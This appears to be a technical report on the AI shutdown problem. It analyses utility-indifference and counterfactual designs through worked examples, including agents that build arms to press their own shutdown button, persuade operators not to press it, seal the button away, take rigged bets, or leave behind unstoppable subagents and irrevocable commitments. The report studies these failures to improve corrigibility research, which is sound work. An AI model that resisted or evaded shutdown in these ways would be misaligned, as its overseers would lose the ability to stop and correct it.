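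1. Choose the a_1 that maximizes E[U_N | O ∉ Press ; a_1].
2. After an observation in Press, choose the a_2 that maximizes U_S. After any other observation, choose the a_2 that maximizes U_N.

Many utility functions lead to this policy. For example, a designer could replace U_S with its exponential and recalculate the correction term to match. An exponential preserves the order of the second actions, so the agent makes the same choice after a press. The new correction term cancels the new expectation as the old one did, so the value of each first action is still v_N. The new utility function is no longer a linear combination of U_N and U_S, but the agent builds the same arm.

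Suppose that "maximize U_N until a press and U_S afterwards" means following this policy. Any function that satisfies the demand produces the same actions by assumption, so it has the same consequences. The answer to Tegmark's question is therefore yes, but the proof only restates the definition.

Suppose instead that the demand allows other policies. Fallenstein thought that step 2 was the only reasonable choice, which leaves the first action open. Someone could propose another rule for choosing that action, and the rule might avoid the arm. But people would then have to decide whether the new rule still counts as maximizing U_N before a press, and Fallenstein held that a theorem cannot settle that.

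### How far the argument goes

The first half of the argument has two small exceptions. When two first actions have the same v_N, functions that agree on everything else can break the tie differently. v_N is also undefined for an action that makes a press certain, so the policy doesn't cover such actions. Neither exception affects the coin example, where the arm beats watching by 10 to 5.

Calling the result "trivial" also understates it. The desiderata are about incentives, and in the coin example two functions that produce the same behavior also create the same incentives. If an expected utility maximizer reliably picks the arm over watching, its utility function must give the arm a higher expected value, which is all the 2015 paper means by "incentivize". The conditioning reading of Desideratum 5 is therefore incompatible with Desideratum 3 wherever the agent can build something like the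 arm. A designer who proves the exact statement of Theorem 5 for a new U has shown that the new U does not satisfy all five desiderata, however different its formula.

The second half of the argument is right that mathematics cannot choose a formalization, but it can rule out combinations of them. *An Impossibility Proof* does this with two conditions, and relates them to the 2015 list:

- Sane pure bets, a possible consequence of Desideratum 5: if two actions lead to the same probability of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U_N.
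- Weak indifference, a possible consequence of Desiderata 2 and 3: if one action has a higher expected U_N than another given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers it.

The original proof concerns bets on a war between two countries, and a comment beneath it suggests how to translate the case to shutdown. Suppose an agent can work in an alarming manner, which makes a press likely, or a reassuring one. It can also choose between a long project, which pays only if nobody interrupts it, and a short job, which pays only if somebody does. With the original payoffs multiplied by ten, the options are:

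| Action | U_N if no press | U_N if press | Probability of a press | Expected U_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, long project | 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Alarming, short job | −1 | 9 | 0.9 | 8 |
| Reassuring, short job | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Reassuring, long project | 9 | −1 | 0.1 | 8 |

Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer the short job if it works alarmingly and the long project if it works reassuringly. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the reassuring short job to the alarming one, since 0 is more than −1 and 10 is more than 9, and the alarming long project to the reassuring one for the same reason. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them: alarming long project over reassuring long project, over reassuring short job, over alarming short job, over alarming long project. The 2015 function satisfies weak indifference but not sane pure bets. It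 ranks the actions by the first column of numbers and picks the alarming long project, which has a true expectation of only 1.

A designer therefore has to abandon at least one of the two conditions, and there are objections to both. The comment beneath the proof gives an objection to sane pure bets. In its example, an AI can raise human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people never want to shut the AI down. The chance of a press is close to zero in both cases, and the virus works sooner, so an AI that satisfies sane pure bets prefers the virus.

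Weak indifference also relies on conditioning, which gives it a flaw of its own. Suppose U_N will turn out to be 0, 5 or 10 with equal probability, and people press the button only when it is 0. The average is then 0 given a press and 7.5 given no press. If the agent builds an arm that also presses the button when U_N is 5, the averages rise to 2.5 and 10, although every outcome is as good and as likely as before. Weak indifference requires the agent to build this arm, even if doing so slightly lowers U_N, and so to double the probability of a press from 1/3 to 2/3. Desideratum 3 forbids this behavior, so weak indifference fails as a formal version of it.

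## Reading "not pressed" as an intervention

The agent in the coin example builds its arm because it averages over only the cases in which nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues thought that "some form of counterfactual (rather than conditional) reasoning" might repair this, and left the details to future work. As well as replacing the vertical bar in the formula with "do", a designer would have to choose which variable to set by hand, whether the agent makes the supposition before or after accounting for what it has seen, and how much weight to give a supposed press relative to a supposed non-press.

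### Two repairs from 2014

Readers of the paper suggested repairs in a 2014 forum thread. A commenter named Karl kept the shape of the 2015 function but let the correction depend on the observation as well as on the first action:

U(a_1, o, a_2) = U_N(a_1, o, a_2) if o ∉ Press

U(a_1, o, a_2) = U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + max_b U_N(a_1, o, b) − max_b U_S(a_1, o, b) if o ∈ Press

Here b runs over the possible second actions. After a press, the agent still does best by taking the action with the highest U_S, and the last term cancels the value of that action. What remains is the U_N the agent could have obtained, after the same observation, by continuing its work. It therefore chooses its first action as if it would keep maximizing U_N even after a press.

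In the coin example, tails with a press is now worth 0, just like tails without one. Building the arm and watching are both worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent has no reason to build the arm.

Karl's function does nothing for Desideratum 4, because the cancellation hides any damage to U_S. Another commenter generalized it with a fixed number p between 0 and 1:

U(a_1, o, a_2) = (1 − p) · U_N(a_1, o, a_2) + p · max_b U_S(a_1, o, b) if o ∉ Press

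U(a_1, o, a_2) = p · U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + (1 − p) · max_b U_N(a_1, o, b) if o ∈ Press

Only one term in each line depends on a_2, so the agent maximizes U_S after a press and U_N otherwise. Once it has picked its best second action, both lines give the same total, so whether an observation counts as a press makes no difference. The agent plans as if it will have to shut down with probability p, whatever the true probability is.

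Suppose the warehouse robot can install a conveyor belt quickly without an off switch, or more slowly with one.

| | No off switch | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Best available U_N | 10 | 9 |
| Best available U_S | −20 | 2 |
| Value when p = 0.1 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 8.1 + 0.2 = 8.3 |
| Value when p = 0.01 | 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 | 8.91 + 0.02 = 8.93 |

The robot fits the switch if p is above 1/23, or about 0.043. As p approaches 0, its first action becomes the same as under Karl's function, and it leaves the switch out. If p were exactly 0, the second line would contain no a_2, and the robot would have no reason to shut down after a press. Karl's function avoids this by keeping U_S and subtracting its maximum.

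Arbital's article on utility indifference describes a similar fixed mixture, which turned the button into an outcome pump. That mixture averages U_N over only the cases without a press, whereas the 2014 function averages it over every observation. With p = 0.25 and a shutdown worth 2, the 2014 function gives watching and the arm the same score, 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.25, while Arbital's mixture gave the arm 8.

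### Soares's version with "do"

Soares replied in the thread with a shorter formula:

U(a_1, o, a_2) = U_N(a_1, o, a_2) + E[U_S | do(O ∈ Press) ; a_1] if o ∉ Press

U(a_1, o, a_2) = U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + E[U_N | do(O ∉ Press) ; a_1] if o ∈ Press

The number p is no longer needed because, as Soares pointed out, doubling U_S has the same effect as doubling its weight. Someone still has to decide how much U_N a unit of U_S is worth. This is a milder problem than guessing c_high, since adding a constant to U_S no longer changes any choice.

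Soares wrote that the method seemed to fulfill all the desiderata. After a press, only U_S depends on the second action, so the agent shuts down (Desideratum 1). If there is no press, only U_N depends on that action, so the agent maximizes U_N (Desideratum 5). Either way the agent gets one share of each function, so it seems to have nothing to gain by causing or preventing a press (Desiderata 2 and 3). A supposed press counts toward the score even when no press happens, so the belt without a switch scores 10 − 20 = −10 and the belt with one scores 9 + 2 = 11 (Desideratum 4).

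He added that he was not very confident, because MIRI had taken a while to notice that its first version had the problem of managing the news. The new formula has that problem too. Soares later specified that the agent calculates the expectation after "do" from its model as it stood before the observation. In the coin example, that makes the added U_N term 5 whatever the coin does. If the agent builds the arm, the 40% of cases without a press are all heads and give it 10, and the other 60% give it 5. The total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, compared with 5 for watching. U_S adds the same amount to both options, so the agent still builds the arm, though it gains only 2 by doing so instead of 5.

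There are at least two ways to remove this incentive. The agent can keep the coin's observed result and change only whether the button is pressed, which is in effect what Karl's function does. Or the designer can have the agent choose the first action that maximizes E[U_N | do(O ∉ Press) ; a_1] + E[U_S | do(O ∈ Press) ; a_1], so that no actual "unpressed" case enters the sum. Under both methods, the arm and watching have equal value. The word "counterfactual" in the 2015 paper covers both methods as well as the formula that fails.

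### The blackmail case

Participants in the thread found a different flaw. One described a deal, credited to Fallenstein, in which the agent gives up 1 unit of U_N and gets 2 back if the button is not pressed, but people are certain to press it. Suppose also that U_N is 0 if the agent refuses and that the agent's second action doesn't affect U_N. Accepting then always loses 1 unit.

To specify what "do" changes, Soares split the observation into a signal, which is either "pressed" or "not pressed", and everything else, including whether people seem to be pushing the button. The intervention sets only the signal. Its result depends on what the promise refers to.

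| | Promise depends on people's physical act | Promise depends on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent supposes | People push, but the signal reads "not pressed" | People push, but the signal reads "not pressed" |
| What it counts for accepting | −1 | −1 + 2 = +1 |
| What it does | Refuses | Pays |
| What accepting really yields | −1 | −1 |

Soares agreed that the agent was open to blackmail. Nobody threatens the agent, so "rigged bet" might be a better name, and another participant also thought the word "blackmail" needed replacing. The agent would take the bet even if it understood the odds, because after a press, U includes the U_N it would have had if the signal had read "not pressed". An improvement in that imagined case is therefore worth as much to the agent as a real one. After a hundred such bets, it would have lost 100 units of U_N and credited itself with 100.

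Soares's first proposed fix was to have the agent act as if nobody could observe the signal or base a decision on it. He thought this would be very hard to set up and "horribly hacky". Another suggestion was a rule against deals that exist only because of some feature of the agent's algorithm, but the person who suggested it thought it too rigid.

### Which variable to set

Both columns of the table have the same agent, goals and payments. They differ only in how the promise relates to the variable the designer chose to set. An intervention leaves a variable's causes unchanged, so it matters where the designer intervenes in the chain from people's decision to the signal to the agent's classification of what it observes. There are three obvious places to intervene.

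A designer can change the list that defines Press. The commenter with the fixed p understood the problem this way, with an agent that should not care whether a given event is classed as a press. The agent supposes that everything happens as it saw it, including the push and the signal, but that these don't count as a command. Someone in the thread asked what that would mean, and whether the agent should imagine that whoever wrote the list had chosen differently that day.

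Setting the signal is Soares's choice. The agent supposes that people push the button and that the reading doesn't change.

The third option is to set the human's decision about pressing the button. *Stop button* proposes giving the agent a causal model with a variable for "human wants to press the button". The agent then simulates the world while constantly resetting that variable to a chosen value. The designer must therefore find a person's wish inside the agent's model, which is much harder than finding a signal.

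If only people push the button, and they are certain to do so, the agent values the same deal as follows.

| What the agent sets to "not pressed" | Promise depends on the list | Promise depends on the signal | Promise depends on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The signal | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| The decision | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Intervening on the list exposes the agent to the fewest bad deals, because few outsiders could make a promise that depends on a list inside the agent. But the agent then plans for a strange world in which people press the button and the agent keeps working as if nothing had happened. If the designer sets the decision instead, the imagined world makes more sense, since nobody in it wants the agent to stop, but the agent accepts losing bets on anything that follows from what people want.

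Setting the decision also raises the question of what the agent does when people want to stop it for ordinary reasons. A critic of the *Stop button* proposal imagined an agent that alarms everyone and then locks the doors to the button, reasoning that their alarm has normal causes and did not come from an intervention. The proposal's author replied that an intervention making people want what they already want changes nothing, so training on cases with interventions should cover the real ones. The critic doubted that what the agent learned from an altered model would apply in an unaltered world.

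A designer can also leave the button alone and intervene on the agent's behavior. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns reward for selling drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. They replace the event "the customer has a wristband" with "the customer would have one if the robot always checked ID", which the robot can't affect. Applied to shutdown, the agent would stop if people would have pressed the button had it followed some default policy. This removes the incentive to cause or prevent a press, but a press made in response to what the agent actually did might not count, which would violate Desideratum 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method is no use to a designer who wants people to have actual control.

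### Armstrong's rare events and Taylor's die

A designer can make the intervention real by building a device that occasionally sets the button at random and having the agent care only about those occasions. Armstrong describes his original method this way in *the best value indifference method so far*, with improbable quantum events that either press the button or block it. The method targets Desiderata 2 and 3. Soares and colleagues add that it avoids the failure on Desideratum 4 that they had proved for their own function.

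The researcher Jessica Taylor gives a cleaner version in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. A three-sided die lands on a with a small probability ε, on b with the same probability, and otherwise on a blank side. On a, a hidden mechanism keeps the button up. On b, it pushes the button down. On the blank side, the button works normally. In this report's notation, the utility function is

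U = q · [die = a] · U_N + (1 − q) · [die = b] · U_S,

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The expected value is roughly ε times q · E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(pressed)].

The agent sees the button but not the die. When the button is pressed, b is the only case it cares about that matches what it sees, so it maximizes U_S even if a person pressed the button, which meets Desideratum 1. It has no reason to press or block the button itself, because force makes no difference in a or b, so Taylor's design also targets Desiderata 2 and 3. With q at 1/2, the agent gives U_S substantial weight before the press, which helps with Desideratum 4, but it also gathers resources and delays important decisions until it has seen the button. With q close to 1, the design becomes a variant of utility indifference,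 and the agent gives almost no weight to whether its subagents obey.

The choice of q can also cause trouble. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Olah and Taylor set q to the probability of a press under the agent's own policy. In their example, shutting down at once scores 10 if somebody presses the button and 0 if nobody does, while making 10 paperclips scores 0 if somebody presses and 10 if nobody does. People press only if the agent makes the paperclips, so whichever action it takes, the other would have scored higher with the button in the same state. The only stable policy is to choose between the two with equal odds. The agent then shuts down half the time although nobody has asked it to, which is hard to reconcile with Desideratum 5.

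Taylor found two problems with the die. One is that the agent makes bad bets, since it acts as if the button had nothing to do with people's attempts to press it. The other, which she credits to Yudkowsky, is that the agent still has a reason to influence people if they resist when the button fails. Suppose people want to stop the warehouse robot on 40% of days, and if the button stays up on those days, they destroy the robot, leaving U_N at 0. With q close to 1, the robot then faces the same totals as a plain U_N maximizer, 6 for going straight to work and 8.1 for first persuading people not to stop it, so it persuades them. Taylor considers telling people not to resist when the button fails, but calls this brittle and unrealistic.

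Caring only about rare events can work well when they resemble ordinary ones. In one version of the concert example, people check the ID of 1% of attendees at random, and the robot's reward for serving drinks depends only on those checks. It then gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults, because the checked attendees are like everyone else. But a blocked press differs from no press. In *all the indifference designs*, Armstrong admits that his method compares pursuing the normal goal after people try and fail to change it with pursuing the new goal after they succeed. He wanted to compare with the case where people never pressed.

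Armstrong's replacement drops the rare events and corrects for the agent's influence directly. Suppose people would press with probability 0.4 if the robot went to work, and persuasion cuts this to 0.1. The method restores the lost 0.3 by giving U_S some weight even when nobody presses. After a press, the robot maximizes U_S alone. Otherwise it maximizes one third U_S and two thirds U_N, so the expected weight on U_S is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. Persuasion is then worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (2/3 × 9) = 5.6, less than the 6.8 the robot expects from going to work.

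Armstrong points out that this agent's bets will be accurate, but the method can fail Desideratum 1 when the robot's own behavior has provoked the press, which is when people most need it to stop. If an action raises the probability of a press from 0.1 to 0.4, the robot gives U_S a weight of only 0.25 after a press, to bring its average weight back to 0.1. If the robot could still pack 9 boxes, carrying on would score 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 and shutting down 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so it would carry on. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent may not follow exactly the goal people want it to.

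### Two inner agents with vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 design splits the two suppositions between two decision-makers inside one machine. Wentworth and Lorell call these decision-makers subagents, but unlike the subagents in Desideratum 4, they are parts of the agent. One maximizes E[U_N | do(unpressed)] and the other E[U_S | do(pressed)], both using everything the machine has observed. The machine takes an action only if both agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action.

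The argument that this works has three steps:

1. The inner agents bet all their influence on the button. The one with U_N gives up control in the event of a press, which it treats as impossible, in return for control if there is no press. The other makes the opposite trade just as gladly. After a press, U_S therefore governs the machine, as Desideratum 1 requires.
2. Before the press, any action they agree on must be at least as good as the default by both measures. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 by U_N and 1 by U_S. The belt without an off switch, at 10 and −20, gets a veto. The belt with one, at 9 and 2, doesn't. This is how the design targets Desideratum 4.
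3. Neither inner agent thinks that anything in the world affects the button, so neither tries to manipulate it. This covers Desiderata 2 and 3.

Wentworth and Lorell were least sure of the third step, because the machine might make bets with outsiders who hold ordinary beliefs. One reader thought that both inner agents would agree to keep the button up if the machine won a lottery, but that example relied on conditioning. The reader then worried that both inner agents, having bet heavily on the button's reading, would want it to be accurate and would not benefit from having people around who might press it. They might agree to seal the button in a vault, which the 2015 definition would count as an incentive to prevent a press. Taylor's problem with resistance also seems to apply, since the inner agent with U_N plans for a button that stays up however hard people push.

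The design treats Desideratum 5 more loosely. Wentworth and Lorell want the inner agent with U_N to have most of the bargaining power, but a reader objected that an agent with a veto can always hold out for a larger share. The default also has to be chosen carefully, because if doing nothing is already the best possible outcome by U_S, the inner agent with U_S vetoes everything and the machine never does any work.

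They don't claim that the machine would maintain its button or protect its operators. If one of its plans killed the operators as a side effect, nothing in the design would penalize that plan.

### False beliefs and losing bets

Taylor's main objection to this design, as to her own, was that the machine will bet that the button moves independently of the people pushing it, so anyone who knows better can profit at its expense. Suppose a bookmaker offers the machine 1 unit of U_N each time somebody pushes the button and it stays up, and takes 10 units each time it goes down. The inner agent with U_N accepts, and the agent with U_S has no reason to object if the bets don't affect U_S. After 40 ordinary pushes, the machine has lost 400 units.

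Whether the machine believes something false depends partly on how we describe it. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare an agent that is certain a coin will never land heads with one that knows the odds but gets the same reward for heads whatever it does. Both will bet against heads at any price. Wentworth likewise says that the "do" belongs to the planning machinery, so the machine can hold correct beliefs and plan as if they were different. This eases the worry that a false belief would spread to the rest of the machine's reasoning, but it doesn't recover the 400 units.

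Wentworth replied to Taylor that the losses were not necessarily a deal-breaker, since he expected corrigible agents to be inefficient in some ways. He still wanted to avoid them, and had no argument that corrigibility required this particular inefficiency. He would first try adding a third inner agent with ordinary beliefs that cared only about making money on the machine's internal bets. Its trades should pull the machine's probabilities back to sensible values. However, it might also profit by influencing the button, and Wentworth had no good argument either way. If the agent had bet on a press at long odds, it would have an obvious incentive to get the button pressed.

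A ban on gambling wouldn't remove the problem, because the robot can do badly without placing any bets. Suppose that on half of all days the programmers walk toward the button and then press it, and that the robot has to choose before any press between stacking another crate and clearing the floor. Stacking is worth 11 if nobody presses the button, clearing is worth 10 if somebody does, and each is worth 0 otherwise. A robot that watched the programmers would choose correctly every day and average 10.5. If an agent of Taylor's kind gives equal weight to a supposed press and a supposed absence of one, it always compares 0.5 × 11 for stacking with 0.5 × 10 for clearing. It therefore stacks every day, even when someone's hand is an inch from the button, and averages 5.5. It ignores the programmers because it supposes that a hidden mechanism sets the button, and their walking toward the button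 is no evidence about what that mechanism will do.

### Whether the loss violates Desideratum 5

If "otherwise maximize U_N" means acting as a U_N-agent would if something outside the world prevented the button from being pressed, the losing bets are correct. A design built on that supposition then passes by definition, just as the 2015 function passed under its own reading. If it means maximizing U_N at the true probability of a press, accepting the blackmail deal is a clear failure, since it yields −1 instead of the 0 from refusing. But under that reading the warehouse robot should also persuade its programmers not to press the button, so maximizing U_N in this sense can't be all that the list requires.

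The remaining reading is that the agent should maximize U_N within the limits set by Desiderata 1 to 4. Refusing the deal would not cause or prevent a press, stop the agent from shutting down, or create a disobedient subagent. Those four desiderata therefore allow the agent to refuse, and refusing yields higher true expected U_N. On this reading, accepting the deal violates Desideratum 5, however small the loss.

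A defender could answer that no agent can satisfy the first four desiderata without accepting some losing bets, but nobody in these discussions proved that. The impossibility proof about bets on shutdown comes closest, but it relies on weak indifference, which goes beyond Desiderata 2 and 3 and can even require an agent to violate Desideratum 3.

Soares and colleagues seem to have taken the stricter view. They credit Armstrong's version with avoiding one failure of their own version, but object that its agents act "as if they have incorrect beliefs" and take bad gambles. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's proposal made the same complaint, that solving the shutdown problem was not supposed to make the agent less capable.

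An assessor can test for the loss by making a press certain and offering the blackmail deal three times, tying the promise first to the list, then to the signal, and then to people's decision. An agent that maximizes U_N wherever it is free to refuses all three deals. If it accepts some of them, its choices should match one row of the table of promises and show which variable the design sets by hand.

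## Deciding what is owed to subagents, and at what cost

Desideratum 4 is meant to prevent an agent from switching itself off on command while leaving behind other machines that keep running. Soares and colleagues thought utility indifference's failure to meet this requirement would be the hardest to fix, because the failure seemed "fairly central" to how the method works.

### Four readings of the requirement

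The agent should have an incentive to construct subagents and successors "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands". That could mean any of the following:

- Ban: the agent never builds a subagent that ignores shutdown commands.
- Condition: U gives the agent an incentive to build a subagent only if the agent expects it to obey.
- Preservation: the agent keeps its own obedience when it rewrites or replaces itself.
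- Inheritance: the agent's subagents obey, and so do any agents that they build in turn.

Each of these cases separates at least one reading from the rest.

| Case | Ban | Condition | Preservation | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tests a crane's stop function carefully but misses a bug, and the crane ignores commands | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| U is 0 for an empty site, 9 for an unstoppable crane and 10 for a stoppable one, so the agent builds the stoppable one | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
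| The agent tidies its own code and deletes the routine that reads the button | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The agent builds an obedient scheduling program, which builds a cement mixer with no off switch | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The word "incentivize" supports reading Desideratum 4 as a condition rather than a ban. An agent that builds an unstoppable crane by mistake does not breach it, but an agent that would rather have an unstoppable crane than no crane does. Because the text mentions "successor agents", it also covers preservation. It does not require inheritance, since the scheduling program does obey shutdown commands. An assessor could reach the same result as inheritance by saying that the agent has not fully shut down while the mixer is turning, but that relies on a broad definition of shutdown. The requirement seems to have little point without inheritance,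 because an agent could escape it by putting one obedient subagent between itself and the mixer.

The broader account of corrigibility earlier in the 2015 paper is stricter, because it allows an agent to create new agents only if they are "also corrigible". Those agents must meet the same condition when they build their own, so every generation must be corrigible. The broader account also excludes subagents that obey but deceive, which the wording of Desideratum 4 allows. For example, a crane program satisfies that wording if it halts at every stop signal but sends the site manager false reports so that no signal comes.

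Later writers have mostly moved toward the stricter version. In the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell want child agents to respond to the button without manipulating it, and they want the same of those agents' own child agents. Nayebi defines the requirement recursively, so that every subagent must shut down on request, leave the switch alone, and meet this same condition for its own subagents, at all future steps.

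### What counts as a subagent

The 2015 paper never defines "subagent", but its main example shows that control software counts as one. In the example, an agent is starting a construction project and writes new software to run all the heavy machinery. Nothing in the example suggests that this software is intelligent or has goals, so a subagent needs neither. The paper also mentions acquiring hardware, starting processes and rewriting source code.

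The requirement also covers copies, which are subagents if the original keeps running and successors if it doesn't. The text leaves open whether a copy must be able to receive the shutdown command. A critic of Wentworth and Lorell's design suggested that the machine would copy itself without the part that carries the button's signal, because it plans as if the right signal will always arrive. The reply was that the machine would aim for an accurate reading, and that what matters is whether the copy respects the signal. If "obey" means stopping whenever a signal arrives, a copy with no receiver always obeys, because no signal ever reaches it. The requirement is only useful if "shutdown commands" means what people send, not what the copy observes.

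A similar gap concerns who sends the command. In the 2015 example, the machinery halts when someone presses the button. If it halted only when the agent sent a message, and the agent switched itself off before sending one, the cranes would keep running.

Desideratum 4 is harder to apply to a hired contractor. The agent doesn't "construct" a contractor, so the text seems not to cover one, but a firm that keeps pouring concrete after the shutdown button is pressed has much the same effect as a mixer that can't be stopped. The agent can't reasonably be required to make every person it hires obey the button. Requiring it to include a cancellation clause in its contracts would be more reasonable, but Desideratum 4 doesn't do so.

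The text is also unclear about whether the agent is responsible for a program it only advised on. If advice never counts, the agent can dictate an unstoppable program for a careless programmer to type in, but if all advice counts, the agent is responsible for every program whose author once asked it a question.

An agent can escape shutdown without creating another agent. Wentworth and Lorell's *a shutdown problem proposal* points out that an agent pursuing only its normal goal might create children that resist shutdown, or more generally might make commitments that are harder to change after the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose an agent wants steel delivered every Monday. It can write an unstoppable purchasing program or sign an irrevocable order for the same deliveries. The steel arrives either way, but a test that looks for subagents catches only the program. Holtman encounters the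 same difficulty in penalizing unstoppable subagents, because the penalty needs definitions of "sub-agent originally created by the agent" and of "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. An assessor will probably learn more by listing everything that would continue after a press than by arguing about which items are agents.

### Theorem 6

Theorem 6 shows that the 2015 function gives the agent no reason to accept even a tiny loss for the sake of stoppability. It uses v_N, the expected value of U_N if nobody presses, and a matching quantity for U_S:

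v_S(a_1) = E[U_S | O ∈ Press ; a_1]

Take two first actions, a_1 and b_1. Suppose that a_1 is better by U_N and b_1 is better by U_S:

v_N(a_1) − v_N(b_1) = ε > 0

v_S(b_1) − v_S(a_1) = δ > 0

Then a U-agent prefers a_1, however small ε is and however large δ is.

The proof of Theorem 4 showed that E[U ; a_1] = v_N(a_1) and E[U ; b_1] = v_N(b_1), so the expected utility of a_1 exceeds that of b_1 by exactly ε, regardless of the loss δ.

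In the construction example, let b_1 be writing the machinery's software with a stop function and a_1 writing it without one. Leaving the function out saves a little programming time, worth 0.001 under U_N. If somebody then presses the button, the machinery keeps moving, which is worse by 1,000,000 under U_S. Suppose the probability of a press is 0.5 in both cases.

| | With stop function | Without |
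|---|---|---|
| v_N, the value if nobody presses | 100 | 100.001 |
| v_S, the value by U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Expected utility without the correction term | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 | 0.5 × 100.001 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = −499,949.9995 |
| First part of f: add v_N | +100 | +100.001 |
| Second part of f: subtract v_S | −0 | +1,000,000 |
| Correction term f | 100 | 1,000,100.001 |
| Value after a press, v_S + f | 0 + 100 = 100 | −1,000,000 + 1,000,100.001 = 100.001 |
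| Expected utility with the correction term | 100 | 100.001 |

The cancellation happens in the second part of f, where subtracting an expected loss of 1,000,000 adds 1,000,000 to f. In general, moving from b_1 to a_1 lowers v_S by δ and raises f by ε + δ, so the value after a press changes by −δ + ε + δ = ε. The agent gains even when people try to shut it down, so it leaves the stop function out.

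Raising the loss in U_S from a million to a billion makes no difference, because the correction term grows to match. Making a press more likely makes no difference either, as long as the press isn't certain. After a press the agent does act on U_S, by Theorem 3, and would then strongly prefer to have a working stop function, but by that time the best it can do is −1,000,000.

The theorem requires ε to be positive. If the stop function takes no extra effort, the agent has no preference between the two versions. If stoppable software takes less effort, the agent writes it for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Holtman suggests using the market for components to make sure that subagents with built-in stop functions are always the cheapest to build, so that the agent would buy those. This would work for ordinary machinery, but not for subagents that the agent writes from scratch, and the price advantage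 would have to last for every component the agent might use.

### The conflict with Desideratum 5

Soares and colleagues observe that this behavior is necessary if the agent is to act precisely as a U_N-maximizer before a press. A U_N-maximizer compares 100.001 with 100 and takes the larger number. Its choice doesn't depend on U_S, so no value of δ can change it. Any function that reproduces its choices exactly will therefore leave the stop function out, whatever correction term the designer uses.

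All three candidates for "maximize U_N before the press" lead to this conflict, but one makes it worse. Suppose stoppable and unstoppable cranes take the same effort to build. Each kind does work worth 10 if it keeps running, but a stoppable crane does none after a press. The probability of a press is 0.4.

| What the agent maximizes | Unstoppable crane | Stoppable crane |
|---|---|---|
| U_N at the true probability of a press | 10 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
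| U_N conditional on no press | 10 | 10 |
| U_N with the button held up by intervention | 10 | 10 |

An agent of the first type has a reason to build machines that ignore the button, and would give up almost 4 units of U_N to do so. The other two types have no such reason, but they would not give up anything to make their machines stoppable. This difference helps predict what an agent will build, though none of the three has the incentive that Desideratum 4 requires.

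Carey and Everitt meet the same problem when they analyse utility indifference. To prove that it can produce an obedient agent, they have to assume that every first action the agent might find best leaves it able to obey afterwards. In the construction example, this means assuming that the software without a stop function isn't the best choice according to U_N.

One requirement must therefore give way. If "otherwise" means that the first four desiderata take priority, then maximizing U_N never takes precedence over stoppability, and the list doesn't contradict itself. This seems to be the most charitable reading of the list, and the function in the 2015 paper fails because it satisfies a different, stricter version of Desideratum 5. But the charitable reading replaces one problem with another, because Desideratum 4 now takes priority over maximizing U_N and nothing specifies when the agent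 has done enough to satisfy it.

### Why not "at all costs"

Soares and colleagues leave open how much an agent should do to preserve its shutdown behavior, but in a footnote they reject preserving it "at all costs". An agent that did so might use up valuable resources "verifying and reverifying that it could shut down if asked".

Stoppability comes in degrees, and the last degrees take a lot of resources to achieve. Suppose the construction agent can write four versions of its crane software.

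| Version | U_N | Chance that the crane stops on command |
|---|---|---|
| No stop function | 100 | 0 |
| Basic stop function | 95 | 0.99 |
| Tested stop function | 80 | 0.999 |
| Endlessly rechecked stop function | 5 | 0.9999 |

An agent that puts stoppability above everything chooses the last version and builds almost nothing. If a fifth version had a U_N of 0 and a slightly better chance of being stoppable, the agent would choose that instead. "Otherwise" never applies, because another check can always add a little certainty.

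### Ways to relax the conflict

The agent could have a fixed limit on how much U_N it may give up to make each machine stoppable. If a basic stop function takes 5 units, the agent will pick it under a limit of 10 but not under a limit of 3. The designer therefore loses stoppability wherever it would exceed the limit, and those cases may well include the fast, heavy machines that people would most want to stop. The designer also has to specify whether the limit applies to each machine or to the whole site. If the 10 units are for the whole site, an agent with a hundred cranes will fit the stop function to only two of them.

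A penalty for failing to shut down is more flexible than a budget. Carey and Everitt describe such a penalty in their account of causal indifference, the family that includes Jessica Taylor's three-sided die. The agent's score is its expected U_N with the button held up plus its expected U_S with the button held down, where U_S is −k if it fails to shut down and 0 otherwise. Each version of the crane software therefore scores its expected U_N minus k times the chance that the crane fails to stop.

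- With k = 1, the agent leaves the stop function out, which scores 99 against 94.99 for the basic one.
- With k = 100, it chooses the basic function, which scores 94.
- With k = 10,000, it chooses the tested one, which scores 70.
- With k = 1,000,000, it chooses the endlessly rechecked one, which scores −95 against −920 for the tested one.

Carey and Everitt prove that some value of k yields an obedient agent, provided that an obedient policy exists and that the agent's best policies keep people vigilant and make shutdown harmless. Their result doesn't limit how much U_N the agent gives up. A designer who sets k very high as a precaution gets the behavior that the 2015 footnote warns about. Under this method, the agent also still makes the bad bets described in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*.

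Another possibility is to set a minimum standard, so that the agent maximizes U_N among the versions that stop with at least a required probability. At 0.99 it chooses the basic function and at 0.999 the tested one, and it has no reason to keep checking after that. The designer gives up any improvement above the minimum. With the minimum at 0.99, the agent would choose the basic version, worth 95, over one worth 94.999 that stops with probability 0.999. Small risks also add up across machines. If a hundred cranes each stop independently with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them stop is about 0.37.

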